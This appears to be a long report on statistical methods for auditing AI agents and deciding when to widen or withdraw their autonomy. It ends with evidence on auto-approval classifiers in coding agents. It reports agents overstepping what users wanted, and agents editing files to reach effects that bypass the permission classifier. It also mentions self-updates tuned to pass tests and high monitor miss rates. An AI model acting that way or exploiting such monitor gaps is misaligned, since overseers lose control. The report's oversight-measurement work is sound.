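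In three policy areas, using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. In the simulation, the score made the interval 46% narrower for the same 10,000 labels, but relying on it too heavily made the interval wider. With $\gamma$ at 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with $\gamma$ at 1, because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated the result. This is the same problem as the one low-score case in region B.

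The language model cut labelling costs to less than a tenth of those of human review, but its mistakes need watching. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable content roughly doubles the measured rate. Pinterest therefore uses several checks:

- Before it launches a metric, it compares the model's results with the majority verdict of three human reviewers.
- Every day, people check a random part of the sample.
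- Staff regularly retest the model on content that policy experts have labelled.
- When the risk score changes, they run the old and new versions side by side to confirm that the estimates agree.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the model's bias gets close to the size of change the metric is meant to detect.

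With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest's system can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Few companies could audit an agent on that scale using only human reviewers. More labels don't always help, because in many policy areas labelling quality and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

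### Correcting an AI judge with a few human audits

An AI judge's mistakes can also hide a real change. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) of Meta explain that the measured change is the true change multiplied by the difference between the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If harm doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the share of flagged actions rises only from 1.4% to 1.8%. They recommend remeasuring the judge's error rates after any change to the product, its traffic, the guidelines or the judge itself.

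*Prediction-powered inference* corrects for these errors without estimating the two rates separately. The AI judge assesses all $N$ actions, and people audit a random $n$ of them. If $\hat Y_i$ is the judge's verdict on an action and $Y_i$ the auditor's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, a common form of the estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}}\bigl(Y_i - \hat Y_i\bigr)$$

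In region B, the judge just described would flag about 209 of the 15,000 actions, or 1.39%. Suppose people audit 1,000 random actions. The judge flagged 14 of the 1,000, and the auditors find that 5 of the 1,000 are harmful. The correction is (5 − 14)/1,000, or −0.9 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is 0.49%.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is useless, because a random sample has, on average, the same mix of judge errors as the full set. If the judge flagged every action, the calculation would start at 100% and the audits would subtract 99.5 points, leaving an estimate of 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that a version of the estimator for yes-or-no labels is unbiased for samples of any size. The formula is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, with the same audit probability for every action.

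*Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) warns that the method fails if the choice of audited cases depends on their outcomes in ways the data don't record. It also fails if developers correct the judge using cases they trained it on, because the judge will look more accurate on those cases than on the rest. In a test on housing prices, this reuse made the confidence intervals too narrow.

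A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than human audits alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's verdicts by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so a weak judge counts for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. The table shows how many human audits region B would need for the same precision, compared with using no judge. It assumes that the judge catches 80% of harmful actions and assesses far more actions than people audit.

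| Judge's false-alarm rate | Audits needed with $\lambda = 1$ | Audits needed with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 times as many | 23% fewer |
| 0.1% | 60% fewer | 64% fewer |

Both judges agree with the auditors at least about 99% of the time, but the one with more false alarms saves little auditing. Harm is so rare that this judge flags more actions wrongly (about 149 a month) than correctly (60).

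According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between predicted and true labels. For the judge with a 1% false-alarm rate, the squared correlation is 0.23, so about 23% fewer labels are needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. In a test reported in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), language models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and prediction-powered inference with an adjustable $\lambda$ brought only a marginal improvement.

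### Choosing which AI judgements to check

People can check some kinds of cases more often than others. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, trace one way of doing this, *active inference*, to a 2024 paper by Zrnic and Candès. The chance $p_i$ that a person checks a case depends on the information the software already has about it, including the AI's verdict. The estimator is still the doubly robust one, but it uses each case's own audit probability $p_i$.

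It makes sense to audit the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong. In region B, the judge with a 1% false-alarm rate makes about 149 mistakes among the 209 actions it flags and only 15 among the other 14,791. The company could audit all 209 flagged actions and a random 791 of the rest. That would cut the standard error to about 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 uniform audits without a judge. Reaching 0.11 with uniform audits would take about 4,000 of them.

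The standard error makes this result look more certain than it is. The 791 audits of unflagged actions would find less than one harmful action on average, and 45% of the time they would find none. When they find none, the estimate would be 0.4%, from the 60 harmful actions that the judge flagged. But finding none in 791 audits is still consistent with up to 56 harmful actions among those the judge didn't flag, so the total could be as high as 116, or 0.77%, which is above the 0.67% at which automating B stops being worthwhile.

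The company also has to set the audit probabilities before each draw. If it changes them based on what auditors have found, it needs a method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work that uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate AI assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although some recent extensions don't.

Ham and colleagues' own method also determines whether to use the AI judge at all. For each case in a pool fixed in advance, it can use a judgment from the AI, from a person, or from the AI and then a person. It stops when the evidence is strong enough to choose between two possible rates. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. Where human review was cheap, it used people almost exclusively. The method requires the rate at which the AI judge makes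 each kind of mistake, so in practice a company would first have both the AI and people judge a pilot sample.

### Harm that is too rare to audit

Suppose the company could accept an irreversible disaster, such as losing its customer database, once in ten years. Regions A and B produce 1.14 million actions a year, so the acceptable rate is about one in 11.4 million actions. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the true rate is no higher takes about 34 million audits that find no disaster. The company would have to audit every action for 30 years, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

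Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

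Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If software has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

By this formula, an agent that has gone a year without a disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of going another year without one, and a 1 in 6 chance of going another five. Other evidence can improve these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it usually improves them much.

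Simulation makes it possible to run far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and write that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. Testing is then limited by how far one can trust the software that runs the tests and decides whether each result is correct. A company could likewise run its agent through millions of simulated tasks, but more tests won't help it detect a kind of disaster that its AI judge can't recognise.

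In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates where ordinary tests stop being useful. Suppose a laboratory can run 100,000 independent tests and wants to know whether the harm rate is $p$ or half of that. If $p$ is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no harm in any of the tests can't halve the odds that the rate is $p$. Tests that try to provoke the harm can be far more informative. In one hypothetical example, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test for harm at a rate of 0.1%. This is a reason to try to provoke an agent into causing a disaster in a disposable copy of the system, although doing so wouldn't show how often disasters happen in normal use.

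Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if their mistakes are independent. In that case, a classifier that misses 1 dangerous command in 1,000 and a reviewer who misses 1 in 10 would together miss only 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence. In an experiment they cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Anthropic's testers likewise caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the company's classifier missed than of those it blocked.

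Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must have separate safety mechanisms. For an agent, this means limiting the damage any mistake can do. For example, an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, whatever its harm rate. Taneja and Weber similarly argue that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable", so they never allow 13 of their 33 classes of action to become automatic, including destructive commands and access to credentials.

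Audits are still useful for estimating the harm that remains possible. Suppose they show that fewer than 0.1% of the 95,000 monthly actions in A and B are harmful, or fewer than 95 a month. If no action can change more than 10 records, the agent can damage fewer than 950 records a month, which the company can restore from backups. The company also has to test the cap, but this is much easier than testing the agent because the cap is a simple rule in separate software. The company should also limit the total number of records changed in each session, since an agent could otherwise damage 10,000 records by repeating the same mistake 1,000 times.

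## When is the evidence strong enough to widen autonomy or withdraw it?

A company can use 299 clean audits to show that a harm rate is below 1%, but only if it sets the number of audits in advance and tests once. In practice, people watch the record and act when it looks good, which makes mistakes much more likely. Some tests stay valid however often the company checks the record, and with a clean record they need only about 11% more audits. Returning a class of actions to human review should take weaker evidence than automating it did, because an unnecessary return usually does less harm than a late one.

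### Checking until the record looks good

A rule that automates a class of actions after 50 clean reviews gives a harmful class repeated chances to pass by luck. If 2% of its actions are harmful and reviewers catch every one, the class has a 36% chance of passing any one window of 50 ($0.98^{50}$) and a 90% chance of passing at least one of the first five windows. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule also gives a skill a new chance with each window, though a person must sign off.

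Stricter tests have the same weakness. With a limit of 1%, the company can allow no harmful cases in 299 audits, one in 473 or two in 628, and each of these tests wrongly passes an agent with a 1% harm rate about 5% of the time. But if the company plans on 299 audits, extends to 473 when it finds a harmful case and extends to 628 when it finds another, its chance of wrongly passing the agent at some point is 9%, and further extensions raise it more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

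Testing many classes at once causes a similar problem. If 20 classes all have a harm rate of 2% and the company reviews 50 actions from each, about seven classes will, by chance, have no harmful actions in the sample. A manager who proposes to automate those seven is choosing classes that are as dangerous as the other 13.

If 20 classes each have a true harm rate of 1% and each gets 299 audits, the chance that at least one class passes is 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of classes. Each class then needs 597 clean audits instead of 299.

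The correction works even if classes tend to fail together, which is likely when one model handles all of them. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two copies of the same model worked in sequence on a large set of tasks. Both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Tests based on *e-values* stay valid under continuous checking. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

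Suppose the company wants to reject the hypothesis that at least 1% of actions are harmful. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate is really 0.1%. After each audit, it multiplies its stake by the probability of the result at a 0.1% harm rate, divided by the probability at 1%. A clean audit multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a harmful case multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. After $n$ audits with $x$ harmful cases, the stake is

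$$E_n = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{n-x}\left(\frac{0.001}{0.01}\right)^{x}$$

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is $0.99 \times 1.0091 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the company loses on average. *Ville's inequality*, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out, limits the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20 in both cases. The company can therefore check after every audit and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the true rate is below 1%.

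This takes 332 audits if there are no harmful cases. Each harmful case cuts the stake to a tenth, and making up that loss takes about 255 more audits.

| Harmful cases found | Audits needed if the number is fixed in advance | Audits needed with continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a likelihood-ratio test like this one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the lower limit at which Wald's test accepts the hypothesis.

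The observations in such a test don't have to be independent, as Bhardwaj and colleagues emphasise, but if the hypothesis is true, each audit must have at least a 1% chance of finding harm whatever the earlier audits found. Random draws from all sessions meet this condition. Auditing 20 actions in a row from one session doesn't, because finding no harm in the first few suggests that the rest of the session is safer than average.

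The test also depends on which harm rate the company bets on. If it bets on 0.1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the stake takes about 445 audits on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 0.5%, as in region B, the stake tends to shrink over time under the same bet, and the company has only about an even chance of ever passing, even though the agent's harm rate is well below 1%. Betting on 0.5% would let the company pass eventually, but only after about 1,900 audits on average.

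*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is still an e-value, so a company that doesn't know which rate to bet on can split its stake between the two. That raises the number of clean audits it needs from 332 to 387. But no choice of bet makes the decision about region B easy, because automation there is worthwhile only below a harm rate of 0.67%, and telling 0.5% from 0.67% takes about 13,000 audits on average.

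A *confidence sequence* is the equivalent for estimates. It gives a range after every audit, and there is a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate. These ranges are wider than ordinary intervals. With 4 harmful cases in 800 audits, the ordinary interval runs from 0.14% to 1.3%, while a simple confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all possible harm rates runs from 0.03% to 2.2%.

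Continuous checking isn't always worthwhile. Medical researchers often use *group-sequential* tests, which check the data at a few planned points and divide the permitted false-positive risk among them. In the simulations in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a group-sequential rule was more likely than e-values to detect a real effect, but the advantage depended on the schedule and reversed under continuous monitoring. A company that decides quarterly whether to widen an agent's autonomy could therefore use a group-sequential test, as long as it doesn't add extra reviews when the agent's record looks good.

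### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories had to choose between full inspection and sampling long before there were AI agents. In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a plan for continuous production lines that switches between the two. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it:

1. Inspect every item until $i$ items in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a fraction $f$ of the items.
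3. On finding a defect, return to step 1.

For an agent, inspection would mean human review before an action runs, so step 2 is a holdout review. If a share $p$ of proposals is harmful and reviewers catch everything, the long-run share of actions under review is

$$F = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

The table shows the result with $i = 300$ and $f = 2\%$.

| Harm rate among proposals | Share reviewed | Harmful actions that run, as a share of proposals |
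|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 29% | 0.71% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21% |

The last column never rises much above 0.71% because a more harmful agent spends more time under full review. Quality engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*.

The plan contains the repeated-look mistake, since a class with a 2% harm rate will eventually produce 300 clean reviews in a row. This does little damage because reviews continue after promotion. At a 2% harm rate, a harmful action will appear in the sample after an average of 2,500 proposals, which restarts full review.

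However, the figures in the table depend on assumptions that agents tend to violate. The calculation requires a production process "in statistical control", which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items. A model update can change an agent's harm rate, and an agent's mistakes cluster within sessions.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but that limit can be much higher than 0.71%. Suppose an agent does no harm under full review, and then every action is harmful once sampling begins. Each cycle would have 300 harmless reviewed actions, then an average of 49 harmful actions that run unreviewed before a reviewer catches one. On average, 49 of every 350 actions, or 14%, would be harmful and unreviewed.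 This is an extreme case, but a milder version could occur if users give the agent riskier tasks once the prompts stop.

Human reviewers also miss harmful actions. If they catch only 40% of them, a class with a 2% harm rate appears to have a rate of 0.8%. Under Dodge's plan, the share of proposals reviewed then falls from 90% to 19%, and harmful actions that run rise from 0.21% of proposals to 1.85%. The plan therefore needs a separate measurement of reviewer sensitivity, for example with planted cases.

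The plan is also limited to defects that inspectors can find without destroying the item (Mikami, 1956, *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*). Similarly, reviewers must be able to judge an action before it runs. The company also needs spare reviewers, because in region B an increase in harm from 0.5% to 1% would raise the average load from about 1,300 reviews a month to 4,400.

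### Choosing a risk threshold with a guarantee

If a classifier gives each action in region B a risk score, the company could automate only the actions that score below a threshold. The method in *Learn then Test* (2021) chooses such a threshold by testing each candidate on cases with known outcomes.

Suppose the company has investigated 3,000 randomly chosen actions from B. It wants harmful actions that run automatically to make up less than 0.3% of B's proposals, or fewer than 45 a month. It decides in advance to test the thresholds in order, starting with the strictest.

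| Share of B automated, lowest scores first | Harmful actions among them | Chance of finding so few if the true figure were 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 5 | 11.5% |
| 90% | 8 | 46% |

The company stops at the first threshold where the last column is above 5% and uses the previous one. Here it would automate 70% of region B. It doesn't need to correct for testing several thresholds because it can break its limit only by wrongly passing the first unsafe threshold it tests, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

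*Conformal risk control*, a related method, gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for more automation. With $n$ investigated cases and $x$ harmful ones below the threshold, it requires

$$\frac{x+1}{n+1} \le 0.003$$

This allows 8 harmful cases in 3,000, so the company could automate 90% of region B. The method guarantees only that harm stays within the limit on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so harm may exceed the limit in any one company. *Learn then Test* keeps the chance of exceeding the limit to at most 5%, which seems more suitable for a company that will set its threshold once and use it for months.

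According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the risk control holds regardless of the quality of the model, so the risk score doesn't have to be good. A poor score means the company can automate less.

The 5% limit holds only if new actions come from the same distribution as the investigated ones. A model update breaks this condition. So does training the agent to avoid approval prompts, because harmful actions may then get lower scores. Repeated checking also invalidates the limit, for example if the company adds 500 audits because the 80% threshold narrowly failed. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a version of the method that replaces the ordinary tests with e-values and keeps a separate running measure of the evidence for each candidate setting.

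### When to withdraw autonomy

Suppose the agent now acts in region B without human approval, and the company audits 300 random actions there each month. At the accepted harm rate of 0.5%, it would find 1.5 harmful actions a month on average. It decides to return B to human review if it finds five or more in a month.

If the harm rate doubles to 1%, this alarm goes off in only 18% of months. It takes more than five months on average to go off, and about 400 additional harmful actions run in that time. When nothing has changed, the alarm still goes off in 1.8% of months, so the company has a 20% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

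An alarm set at three harmful cases would catch the doubling in 58% of months, but would also go off in 19% of normal months. At the costs given earlier, each false alarm loses fairly little. An unnecessary month of review costs 15,000 units and prevents 11,250 in harm, a net loss of 3,750, while leaving B automatic for a month after harm doubles loses 7,500. If each false alarm leads to one month of review, the more sensitive alarm is worthwhile as long as harm doubles more often than about once every three and a half years.

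Given these costs, the company should go back to review if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that harm has doubled. That is a much lower standard than the 95% confidence it wanted for promotion. A mistaken return to review is also easier to correct, because review produces new verdicts.

Small samples remain a problem even when evidence is added up across months. If the harm rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, a likelihood-ratio test comparing those two rates, started at the moment of the change, needs more than 1,500 audits on average to reach a ratio of 20. That takes over five months at 300 audits a month. Bigger changes are much easier to detect. If the rate jumped to 3%, a test designed for that increase would need roughly 100 to 150 audits, or about two weeks.

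Audits that target suspected weaknesses find problems faster than random audits. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who choose which kind of case to test next based on earlier results. The auditors test the hypothesis that the system performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of cases. At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious group, tests a random case from it and updates a running stake in a bet against that hypothesis. In some experiments, the auditor reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

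For example, an engineer who suspects that the updated agent mishandles backup commands might test the hypothesis that at most 1% of these commands are harmful by betting that 10% are. Each harmful command found in an audit multiplies the stake by 10, and each clean one multiplies it by about 0.91. Two harmful commands in 18 audits are enough to raise the stake to more than 20 times its starting value.

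Targeted audits like these are much better for withdrawing autonomy than for granting it. They can prove that a weak spot exists, but an auditor who finds none may just have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that passing such an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a weak spot if one exists. The results also can't be used to estimate the average harm rate, because the auditor sought out difficult cases.

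A similar test could stop a single session. *E-valuator* (2025) turns a checking model's scores for an agent's steps into a running test of whether the session will succeed, with a controlled rate of false alarms. It mentions early detection of harmful sessions as a possible use.

### Which changes should void old evidence?

The company often knows that something has changed before any audit can show the effect. If it thinks a new model has at least a one-in-three chance of doubling the harm rate in region B, it should return that region to human review on the day of the update.

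An organization that counts audits from before a model update may be relying on evidence about a different agent. Suppose it spreads 300 audits evenly over a year, all of them clean, and the vendor updates the model at the start of December. Only the 25 December audits cover the current version, and 25 clean audits can't rule out a harm rate of 11% at 95% confidence.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when old logs can predict what happens after a change. Everything the change isn't meant to affect must stay the same, because an undeclared change to a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind an unchanged name makes the logged steps unrepresentative. The agent must also not know about the change in advance, since an agent whose prompt mentions a new gate may act differently before the gate does anything.

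Some evidence can survive a change. Zhao and colleagues replay each logged session under the new rule, up to the first step where the new rule would have done something different:

- If no step differs, the logged outcome still counts.
- If the new rule would have stopped the session, any harm before that point still counts, and the company has to say how it values the unfinished task.
- If the session would have continued differently, the log can't show what would have followed. The company can restore a saved copy of the system at that step and run the agent from there.

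The same procedure works for a new model if the company can run that model on the logged inputs. The old evidence applies to sessions where the new model acts exactly as the old one did throughout, so the company can concentrate its new tests on the other sessions. The two models are more likely to differ at some point in longer sessions, so the old evidence applies to fewer of them.

Zhao and colleagues used a test environment for shell commands to assess two gates that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to decide about either gate, because it contained no refusals. Rerunning only the sessions that each gate would have interrupted led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. Predictions from the reruns were wrong when the agent's prompt announced the gate.

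A new tool mainly affects the classes of actions that use it, although it can also change how the agent approaches other tasks. New users or tasks can raise the harm rate even if the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, accounts for this by asking separately whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets is still valid during a crash but no longer applies.

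In this November 2026 proposal, the software keeps a list of what each piece of evidence depends on. When something on the list changes, the software recalculates what the agent may do, within a ceiling set by a person. Each set of permissions has a version number, which is attached to every action approved under it. If the permissions shrink while an approved action is waiting in a queue, the action's number is out of date, and the software can reject it. This matters for approval gates because an agent may carry out an action long after someone approved it.

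Shajari tested the system on a simulated trading platform. Replacing the model reduced the agent's permissions. So did unfamiliar market conditions, which lowered the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and suspended live trading until conditions returned to normal. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect on permissions. In another test, the software rejected an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker.

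These tests show that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are right. The company still has to list every dependency, and a change to an unlisted dependency won't trigger anything. Permissions also depend on policy as well as evidence. Given the same evidence about the same market change, a cautious policy ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The paper describes gradually expanding an agent's permissions but doesn't demonstrate it.

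*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) also proposes that agents lose autonomy automatically when their measured performance gets worse, for example after a model upgrade. One measure is how often an agent finishes editing code without any check after the last edit. In 45 real sessions by one developer, this happened in an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes. The prototype records whether a check ran but not whether the code passed, so this measure can miss a decline in an agent that still runs its tests.

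### Testing every update

An agent that rewrites its own prompts, memory or tools can change far more often than its vendor releases models. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes testing each update before it becomes permanent. The update must stay frozen during the test, and the test cases must be new, since an agent that has seen them could tune its update to pass. The update must clearly improve at least one chosen measure, make no protected measure much worse, and satisfy fixed rules such as limits on tool access. An update that passes then runs on a limited share of the work, and the company restores the old version if problems appear, although this can't undo actions such as deleting a database or sending an email.

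Testing many updates brings back the repeated-look problem, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Lonkar therefore gives the $j$-th test a share of the permitted error proportional to $1/j^2$, so the total stays within the limit however many tests follow. Under this rule, with a total error of 5%, the simpler test of whether harm is below 1% would require 348 clean audits for the first update and 806 for the tenth.

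Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed a harm rate 0.1 percentage points above the previous version's, ten updates could raise region B's harm rate from 0.5% to 1.5% without failing a test. To prevent this, Lonkar compares the protected measures with a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference requires a separate "bridge" test against the old one, with its own stated tolerance, so the company always knows the largest total loss it has allowed.

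The paper tests the acceptance rule only in simulation. Each campaign had 10 updates. On average, half were harmful, and each harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10. In one condition, an automatic evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, so harmful updates seemed to improve the score by 0.15. A rule that used the evaluator's scores without correcting them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. Lonkar's rule, which estimates the evaluator's bias by comparing it with a more trusted procedure on separate cases, accepted no harmful updates.

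The correction works only if those separate calibration cases are representative. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.05 on the calibration cases but by 0.25 in the test, and the rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. A company would make the same mistake if it measured its AI judge's errors on last year's agent and used them to correct this year's results.

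The method also needs a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update needs 84,564 observations for each measure, and the hundredth needs 231,929. Even if the company investigated every action, Region B would take more than five months to produce 84,564 observations. About 80% of those would be used to measure the evaluator's bias. The formulas allow for the worst possible variation in scores, and Lonkar notes that methods that use the actual variation can need less data. Rare harm varies little from case to case, so a company could probably manage with far fewer observations. But an agent that updates itself every day would still change faster than people could audit it.

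## How good is the evidence behind automatic approval in today's coding agents?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each replaced some human approvals with automatic ones and published figures to support the change. The figures show that the automatic checks seldom get in the way, and they give some reason to think that Anthropic's check works better than a user who clicks through prompts. They don't show how often automatically approved actions do harm, because none of the companies reports a random audit of those actions.

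Anthropic's figures come from its two reports on auto mode, the setting in which a classifier approves Claude Code's actions. OpenAI's come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), and Meta's from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026).

| Evidence | Cases | Source of the labels | What it can measure |
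|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first report | 10,000 tool calls by employees | not stated | needless blocks |
| Anthropic, first report | 52 overeager actions that came to light | employees' denials and later flags | misses among noticed harm |
| Anthropic, August | flagged sessions from opted-in accounts | an AI model | harm among flagged sessions |
| Trębacz and colleagues | requests that users had approved | the users | agreement with approvals |
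| Trębacz and colleagues | partly synthetic dangerous actions | the test designers | recognition of known dangers |
| Adams and colleagues | 535,290 code changes | reverts and incident reports | recorded harm after automation |

### Anthropic's first report

In auto mode, tools that can't change anything run immediately, and so do file edits inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results. A quick first stage approves most actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest.

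Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. These rates measure how often the classifier interrupts harmless work, so a classifier that approved everything would have got a perfect score. Anthropic doesn't explain in the report how it established that the calls were benign. If it assumed that ordinary traffic is harmless, it would have counted any harmful call the classifier approved as a correct approval.

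The safety test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. They came from sessions where an employee denied the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them. Nine misses out of 52 is the only whole number that rounds to 17%, and it gives an exact 95% interval from 8.2% to 30.3%. (The first stage's miss rate, 6.6%, doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so the published figures may be averages over several runs.)

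The interval accounts only for chance. The collection could not include harm that nobody noticed, and the harmful actions people notice are probably more blatant, which should make them easier for a classifier to catch too. Suppose that for each of the 52 actions in the collection, people overlooked another harmful one, and that the classifier would miss half of the overlooked actions. It would then miss 35 of 104, or 34%.

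Anthropic also used the 52 cases to design the classifier. It tuned the first stage on them, and it left tool results out of the input partly because the classifier scored worse on these cases when it saw both tool results and the agent's own messages. A classifier tends to do better on cases used to design it, so the 17% may make this one look somewhat better than it is. A later test with Apollo Research, a safety company, avoided this problem. According to Anthropic, Apollo tested an improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. However, these attacks were synthetic.

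The two results from the first report can't be combined into a harm rate either. If 0.1% of 10,000 actions were harmful, the classifier would let about 2 of them run. If 1% were harmful, it would let 17 run. It would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions either way, so a user would notice little difference between the two cases.

It will also be harder to add new cases to the collection. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic, so employees see fewer prompts they could deny. Users can still identify needless blocks, because Claude Code lists recently blocked actions and lets them approve any of them. But when the classifier wrongly allows an action, no human verdict is recorded, as in region B.

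### Independent tests with vague requests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cleaning up old files. Each task had a clear goal but left the permitted targets or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that should have been stopped according to an answer key.

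This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions that did reach it, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap with Anthropic's 17% to a very different workload.

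Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of three products:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

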